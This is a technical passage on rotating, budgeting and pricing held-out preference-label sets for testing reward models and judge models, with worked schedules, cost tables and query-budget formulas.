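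The method ranks each search by a key, u^(1/w), where u is the search's random number and w is the number of times people made it. This gives common searches a higher chance of selection. For example, a search made twice with a random number of 0.81 has a key of 0.9, so it ranks above a search made once with a random number of 0.85.

Storing a number for every search would take a lot of space, so the researchers compute the numbers with a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. Adding a new code word to the text produces a new number. A second hash function determines when each search switches to the new code word.

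In the published version, the switching times change from one cycle to the next, so a search that enters early in one cycle can stay until late in the next, for a total of almost two cycles. A team that wants every item to leave after one cycle can base the second hash on the item's text alone.

#### Results and limits

The researchers simulated the method on Bing logs from 2019 and 2020. They used samples of 1,000 searches from the previous 12 months, and each monthly update gave 10% of searches new numbers. The table shows the results for image search.

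| Sampling method | Average overlap between consecutive samples |
|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.24% |
| Keep all random numbers | 94.1% |
| Redraw 10% each month | 85.0% |
| Redraw 20% each month | 75.0% |

At the 10% setting, about 150 of the 1,000 searches were replaced each month. Roughly 60 of those would have changed anyway because people's searches changed. The number of searches needing new judgments was almost constant after the first month, which suits annotation teams better than one large batch a year.

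Astrakhantsev and colleagues also estimate that reusing the labels for a sample of 1,000 image searches for a month would take about 95% fewer judgments than judging everything again each day. The saving comes from keeping the labels, regardless of how the sample was chosen, and depends on search results barely changing from day to day. A team can expect similar savings for reward models tested on stored comparisons, but not for policies.

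The experiments measured the validity and overlap of the samples but not how much rotation reduces overfitting, so they don't show that a rotation rate of 10% or 20% is safe. The researchers suggest matching the rate to how long labels stay valid. If labels are valid for a year, the whole sample should be replaced within a year.

To adapt the method to preference labels, a team would rank conversations instead of searches, so that all comparisons from one conversation enter and leave the set together. The current policy should write the responses to new prompts, and the team should record when each comparison joined the set. If most prompts occur only once and the logs cover 12 months, about 8% of the set will change each month without redrawing. Redrawing another 10% raises this to about 17.5%, or 350 of 2,000 comparisons a month.

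### Linking old and new sets

When a reward model scores 81% on the old set and 73% on its replacement, the drop could come from overfitting to the old set or from harder items in the new one. A team can separate the two by scoring several fixed models on both sets. These should include outside models and earlier versions whose developers never used the old set's answers.

| Version | Old set | New set | Change |
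|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model A | 68% | 66% | −2 |
| Outside model B | 72% | 68% | −4 |
| Release from before the old set's first query | 74% | 71% | −3 |
| Current version | 81% | 73% | −8 |

The anchors scored 3 points lower on the new set on average, so the new set is probably about 3 points harder. The current version dropped 8 points, which leaves 5 points as the estimated overfitting. If it had scored 78% on the new set, the harder items would have explained the whole drop.

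This estimate has sampling error. If the current version and an anchor are both right or both wrong on 80% of comparisons, and each set has 2,000 items, the 95% interval around the extra drop is about 2.8 points each way. An extra drop of five points would therefore be clear evidence of overfitting, while a drop of two points could be due to chance.

Anchors should cover the range of scores the team cares about. Stronger models lost fewer points than weaker ones on the replacement test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so anchors much weaker than the current version may overstate how much harder the new set is for that version.

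The comparison is also harder if the current policy wrote the responses in the new set, because every reward model trained on older responses, including the anchors, may do worse on them. A team that has kept the old policy can have it answer some of the new prompts and collect labels for those pairs too. If scores drop only on the current policy's pairs, that suggests the change in responses caused the drop.

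*FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds questions about recent events, recommends rerunning models on a fixed group of old questions and reporting those results separately from results on new questions. The same practice suits a preference set, because plotting scores from the old set and then the new one as a single line would make the 8-point drop look like a loss of quality.

The team should keep the anchor models runnable and score them on every later set. It can then compare the first set with the sixth directly, with a standard error of about 1.4 points if it uses one anchor. If it uses a different anchor for each replacement, the standard error grows to about 3.2 points over five replacements. Models available only through another company's servers are risky anchors because the company may change or withdraw them.

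### Moving used sets to a more open tier

A set retired from one tier can still be useful in a more open one. A sealed test set can become a validation set, or move straight to development, where engineers can read its items and labels. After that, the team can train on them.

When a sealed set becomes a validation set, the results developers have already learned from it still count against its query budget. For example, if the budget is ten pass/fail results and developers have learned two release decisions from the set, eight remain. If developers have seen exact scores or individual items, the set should move straight to the development tier.

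Sets should never move back to a more restricted tier. Once engineers have read a comparison, they may build what they learned into any later version, and no waiting period can undo this. Even a development set that nobody has opened for a year has probably influenced the current training data or the judge model's prompt.

Semi-stable sampling needs an additional rule because an item that leaves the sample can return later, which Astrakhantsev and colleagues say prevents them from using the labels for training. A team could keep a permanent list of demoted items and block them from returning. Blocking has little effect on the sample when most prompts occur once, but if users often repeat certain prompts, it would gradually make the sample less typical.

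*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems in obscure languages, has published a refresh schedule. Starting in November 2026, its organizers plan to add at least 40 new private problems every six months. They may also add a new language, in which case the language added before it is demoted from private to public. At each refresh, they plan to rerun every reported model on the public and private problems together to keep scores comparable.

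### A twelve-month schedule for three tiers

The schedule below is for a team that releases a new reward model every three months. Each validation or sealed set has 2,000 comparisons and supports ten pass/fail queries at a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%. New labels enter at the sealed tier and move down every six months.

| Month | What the team does | New labels |
|---|---|---|
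| 1 | Splits 5,000 comparisons at random into a development set of 1,000, set A for validation and set B as the sealed test, then scores the anchors on all three | 5,000 |
| 2 | Labels 400 pairs from the current policy and relabels 200 old comparisons | 600 |
| 3 | Makes the first release decision on set B | 0 |
| 4 | Compares stored prompts with recent ones | 0 |
| 5 | Repeats the checks from month 2 | 600 |
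| 6 | Makes the second release decision on set B and has annotators label set C | 2,000 |
| 7 | Makes set C the sealed test, moves B to validation and A to development, then scores the anchors on C | 0 |
| 8 | Repeats the checks from month 2 | 600 |
| 9 | Makes the third release decision on set C | 0 |
| 10 | Compares stored prompts with recent ones | 0 |
| 11 | Repeats the checks from month 2 | 600 |
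| 12 | Makes the fourth release decision on set C and has annotators label set D | 2,000 |

The month 7 rotation repeats in month 13, with set D as the new sealed test. The schedule requires 11,400 labels in the first year and 6,400 in each later year. Set A allows ten validation queries in the first half of the year. Set B has already received two release queries by month 7, so it allows eight more queries in the second half.

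The 400 new pairs in each check join the development set after the team uses them to measure agreement. The 200 comparisons for relabeling should come from the development set, so the check doesn't expose hidden items to more people.

The schedule saves labels by using each set in two hidden tiers, but the validation set is six months old when the second half of the year begins. Its responses come from an older policy than those in the sealed set, so part of any gap between the two tiers will come from the difference in policy. The anchor scores from month 7 show how large that part is. A team whose policy changes quickly may prefer to collect a new validation set as well, which would add 2,000 labels every six months.

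Keeping the chance of a large error to 5% across all three hidden sets used in the first year would reduce the budget from ten answers per set to eight.

The dates are the latest times for replacement, and any of the triggers can bring them forward. If set A runs out of queries in month 4, the team can order set C early or continue on the development set until month 7. If agreement on the current policy's responses has dropped by 9 points at the month 5 check, the team should collect new comparisons before training the policy further against the same reward model.

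## Choosing a plan by labeling cost

The twelve-month schedule uses 11,400 labels in its first year. A team could spend far less by keeping one hidden set for the whole year, or far more by buying a new set for every decision. The right choice depends on what a label costs, how long it stays useful and how serious a wrong decision would be.

### Ten decisions under four plans

Suppose a team will decide ten times whether a new reward model clears a fixed pass mark. It accepts a 5% chance that at least one of the ten scores is more than 5 points too high. Renggli and colleagues describe four ways to supply the labels, and the query-budget formulas give these totals.

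| Plan | Calculation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh set for each decision | 10 × ln(10/0.05)/0.005 | 10,600 |
| One reused set, with pass/fail answers | (10 ln 2 + ln(1/0.05))/0.005 | 1,986 |
| One set, with answers withheld until the end | ln(10/0.05)/0.005 | 1,060 |
| A new set after each pass, if three versions pass | 4 × ln(10/0.05)/0.005 | 4,240 |

The last plan needs a fourth set because decisions remain after the third pass. Its label total allows a 5% chance of a large error in each set. Limiting the chance of a large error in any of the four sets to 5% overall would take about 5,350 labels.

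The fresh sets cost more than five times as much as the reused set, but they let developers see exact scores and read every mistake after each decision, because the next decision uses different labels. Developers can also draw each set from current prompts and the current policy's responses. A team that already buys about 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons a month for training can test on each batch before training on it, which adds little to the labeling bill.

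With the reused set, developers get ten pass/fail answers but can't see the items until after the last answer. Withholding the answers costs least, but developers learn nothing from the set while they work, so this plan suits a team that has ten finished candidates or can rely on its development set. If the set is replaced after each pass, developers can study the old items whenever a version passes.

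These totals apply to reward models and judge models. Policies can't share stored labels, so testing ten of them on the same 1,986 prompts would take 19,860 verdicts, while testing each on a fresh set of 1,060 prompts would take 10,600. If prompts are cheap, fresh sets are the better choice for policies.

### What human labels cost

Crowd labels cost well under a dollar each. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and adds a 42.857% fee for corporate customers, for a total of $17.14 an hour. At two minutes per comparison, each label costs $0.57. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset for reward models, gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

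Expert labels cost much more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated legal documents written by a language model, taking a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for recruits from a data company and $1,000 an hour for lawyers from law firms, or about $4 and $32 per comparison. These are estimates, since many of the lawyers worked for free.

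Long documents and files raise the price further. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an expert's first review of a model's work took 109 minutes on average. This cost $86 at median wages, but reviewers this experienced probably cost more.

The table applies three of these prices to the four plans. The first two money columns assume two minutes per comparison.

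| Plan | Hours at 2 minutes each | Crowd, $17.14 an hour | Lawyers, $125 an hour | Professional work, $86 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sets | 353 | $6,100 | $44,200 | $912,000 |
| Reused set | 66 | $1,100 | $8,300 | $171,000 |
| Answers withheld | 35 | $600 | $4,400 | $91,000 |
| New set after each of three passes | 141 | $2,400 | $17,700 | $365,000 |

With crowd labels, fresh sets cost $5,000 more, which is probably less than the cost of the engineering time that the more detailed feedback saves. With GDPval's reviews, even the reused set would take about 3,600 hours of expert work.

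Actual bills are often higher than these estimates. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid Prolific workers £15 an hour to classify uses of the word "they". A strict accuracy screen kept only 18 of the 41 workers who had reported expertise in English, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93. Losing the same share of workers would raise the crowd price of the reused set from $1,100 to about $2,600. Preference labels have no answer key, so a team should screen annotators with attention checks. Removing annotators who disagree with the majority would make preferences look more consistent than they are.

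Median times also understate the total. The medians implied about 170 hours for the lawyers' whole project, but it took 242 because some judgments were slow. Scoring one document against a list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison. Comparisons also matched the intended quality ranking more often, although the lawyers' apparent preference for longer documents may explain much of that advantage.

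Hourly rates for experts vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists December 2026 rates from $24 to $300 an hour across platforms for work in law, medicine and finance. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives an average of $111 an hour at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor supplied that figure itself. It covers what experts receive, so the developers probably pay more.

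Collecting labels also takes time. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week with fewer than 20 annotators. At that rate, the reused set would take up to a week and the ten fresh sets about four or five weeks.

### When the ranking changes

Every total is proportional to 1/ε², so changing the tolerance never changes the order of the plans, but it does change the size of the difference between them. At a tolerance of 10 points, fresh sets take 2,650 labels and the reused set takes 496, a difference of about $1,200 at the crowd price. At 2.5 points, the totals are 42,400 and 7,940, a difference of about $144,000 at the $125 rate for lawyers.

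More decisions favor reuse. The table keeps the 5-point tolerance and the 5% failure probability.

| Decisions | Fresh sets | Reused set | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,480 | 880 | 740 |
| 10 | 10,600 | 1,990 | 1,060 |
| 32 | 41,400 | 5,040 | 1,290 |
| 100 | 152,000 | 14,500 | 1,520 |

Replacing the set after each pass becomes more attractive as the number of decisions grows, provided few versions pass. Over ten decisions, replacement costs more than reusing one set if even one version passes before the last decision. Over 32 decisions, it costs less if at most two versions pass, and over 100, if at most six do. These comparisons hold the total failure probability at 5%.

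Reusing a set has less advantage over labeling fresh ones when labels go stale quickly. Suppose the team makes one decision a month for ten months. The team needs two sets if labels stay valid for five months, but if they stay valid for only one, it needs a new set for each decision, just as it would without reuse.

| Labels stay valid for | Fresh sets | Reused set | Answers withheld until each set retires |
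|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10,600 | 1,990 | 1,060 |
| 5 months | 10,600 | 2,860 | 2,120 |
| 2 months | 10,600 | 5,990 | 5,300 |
| 1 month | 10,600 | 10,600 | 10,600 |

If the policy changes every two months, reuse still saves 44% of the labels, but developers lose the exact scores and error analysis. A team in this position may find fresh sets worth the extra cost, particularly at crowdworker prices.

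### Charging for each query

All four plans require the team to predict how many decisions it will make. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) removes that requirement by charging for each query and putting the fees toward future labels. The server holds two hidden sets of equal size and answers queries as follows.

1. It scores the submitted model on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by no more than half the tolerance, it returns the score on the first set plus a small amount of random noise, and charges a low price.
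3. If they differ by more, the query has exposed overfitting. The server retires both sets and charges the user whatever it still needs to buy two new ones, each three times as large.
4. It answers the query with the new sets and releases the old ones as training data.

The server also replaces the sets when they reach a maximum number of queries. By then, the low charges have paid for the replacements.

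The low price for query number i, measured in labels, is 96/(τ²i), where τ is the tolerance. The price falls as queries accumulate because each additional query fixed in advance requires fewer extra labels than the one before. With high probability, a user who makes M non-adaptive queries, none of which depends on an earlier answer, pays at most

(96/τ²)(1 + ln M)

For a user whose queries depend on their own earlier answers, the limit is

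c × √M × ln²(M/β)/τ²

where c is a constant and β is the chance that the cost exceeds the limit. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 multiplies the first limit by 1.8. In the second, √M alone grows tenfold, and the squared logarithm adds to that. These growth rates are close to the best possible.

The server doesn't have to track who made a query or whether it was adaptive. But colleagues who share answers count as one user, so the adaptive limit applies to their total number of queries. The limit covers only the total bill, so a single query that exposes overfitting can still be very expensive. Woodworth and colleagues offer a variant based on Thresholdout that spreads the cost of new sets over many such queries, but non-adaptive users pay more.

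The original scheme's constants make it impractical for most preference sets. At a tolerance of 5 points and β = 5%, it needs about 73,000 labels before the first query, and ten queries at the low rate require another 112,000. The reused set needs 1,986 labels to answer ten pass/fail queries, but it doesn't provide scores or allow an unlimited number of queries. Woodworth and colleagues call their constants pessimistic and expect better analysis to reduce them. They didn't test how many labels typical users would have to supply.

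#### A label allowance inside a company

A company could apply the same idea by using the pass/fail formula to set how many labels each answer deducts from a team's allowance. At a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, a set needs 599 labels to start with and about 139 more for each visible answer. Two teams sharing the 1,986-label set could therefore each receive an allowance of 693 labels, enough for five pass/fail answers. An exact score would use about 1,520 labels, more than both allowances together, which would discourage teams from asking for one.

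The charges should pay for the next set, because adding labels to the current one doesn't restore its budget.

The company could also charge extra when a version scores much higher on the development set than on the hidden set. But developers can learn about the hidden set from the charge. If the charge creates a third possible reply, the 1,986-label set supports only six queries instead of ten. The company may also charge the wrong team if both teams' earlier queries contributed to the overfitting.

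Release tests on the sealed set should come out of a central budget. Otherwise, a team that has used up its allowance has a reason to skip the test or argue that its change is too small to need one.

### Weighing labels against wrong decisions

A failure probability of 5% is a convention, and the right value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Users of ease.ml/ci choose what happens when a result is too uncertain to call. The software can fail the version, which prevents false promotions, or pass it, which prevents missed improvements. Renggli and colleagues' users mostly wanted uncertain versions to pass when they were testing for obvious bugs, and to fail when customers would notice the change.

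A team can use the same two costs to decide how many labels to buy. Suppose half of its candidate reward models are 3 points better than the current one and half are no better. A false promotion costs $100,000 in wasted policy training and repairs, and a missed improvement costs $50,000 in delay. Each candidate disagrees with the current model on 20% of comparisons, so the standard error of its measured gain on n labels is about √(0.2/n). The team promotes a candidate if its measured gain is above 2 points.

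| Labels | Useless candidates promoted | Improvements missed | Expected cost of errors | Total with crowd labels | Total with lawyers at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16% | 31% | $15,600 | $15,900 | $17,700 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 24% | $9,900 | $10,500 | $14,100 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 16% | $5,100 | $6,200 | $13,400 |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | 8% | $2,100 | $4,400 | $18,700 |
| 8,000 | Almost none | 2% | $600 | $5,100 | $33,900 |

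Of these sizes, 4,000 is best at the crowd price and 2,000 at the lawyers' price, assuming both kinds of label measure what the team cares about. At the lawyers' price, the team accepts missing 16% of real improvements because finding more would cost more than it saves.

The team could reject every candidate without collecting any labels, at an average cost of $25,000 per decision, so no test can save more than that. At GDPval's $86 per review, $25,000 buys only 290 comparisons, far too few to detect a 3-point gain reliably. The team should therefore keep its current model until it has a candidate expected to bring a larger gain.

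Reusing labels spreads their cost over several decisions. If ten decisions use the same 4,000 labels from lawyers, the labels cost $1,700 per decision, and the total cost per decision falls to about $3,700. If overfitting to the reused set inflates every candidate's measured gain by a full point, the share of useless candidates promoted rises from 0.2% to 8%, and the total cost per decision rises to about $5,700. That is still less than half the $13,400 total per decision with a fresh set of 2,000 labels each time. Reuse is therefore cheaper in this example even with moderate overfitting, though much larger inflation would reverse the result.

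The cost of a false promotion is the hardest number to estimate, because a few severe failures can account for most of it. When experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated about 3% of its results catastrophic and another 26% unfit for use. Patwardhan and colleagues left catastrophic mistakes out of their cost estimates. A new version could score higher on average but make such mistakes more often, so a team should base its estimate on the worst plausible failures as well as the typical ones.

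### When to choose a smaller set

A smaller set, with less certain results, makes sense when a later test will catch a false promotion at low cost. If a sealed test limits the cost of a false promotion to $10,000 in the example above, sending every candidate to that test costs an average of $5,000 per decision. A validation test can't save more than this, so it justifies at most 1,200 labels from lawyers at $125 an hour. The $10,000 should include the value of the query used on the sealed set, which supports only a few.

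A small set can also be enough when the team expects a large difference. If two reward models disagree on 30% of comparisons, 300 labels give a standard error of 3.2 points, enough to detect a 10-point gain. GDPval's expert-graded set has only 220 tasks. For a single query on that many tasks, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 8.3 points, with a 5% probability of failure. This is precise enough to distinguish GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% from GPT-5's 39.0%, but not GPT-5's from o3's 35.2%.

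A team that can't afford enough labels should widen its tolerance rather than accept a higher failure probability, which saves few labels. Renggli and colleagues call widening the tolerance a "cheap mode" and say that one or two extra points usually cut the number of labels needed about tenfold.

A small set is poor at detecting rare, serious failures. If 1% of a policy's responses are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance. A team worried about such failures needs a larger sample or a separate set of prompts chosen to provoke them, even if 300 labels are enough to compare average quality.
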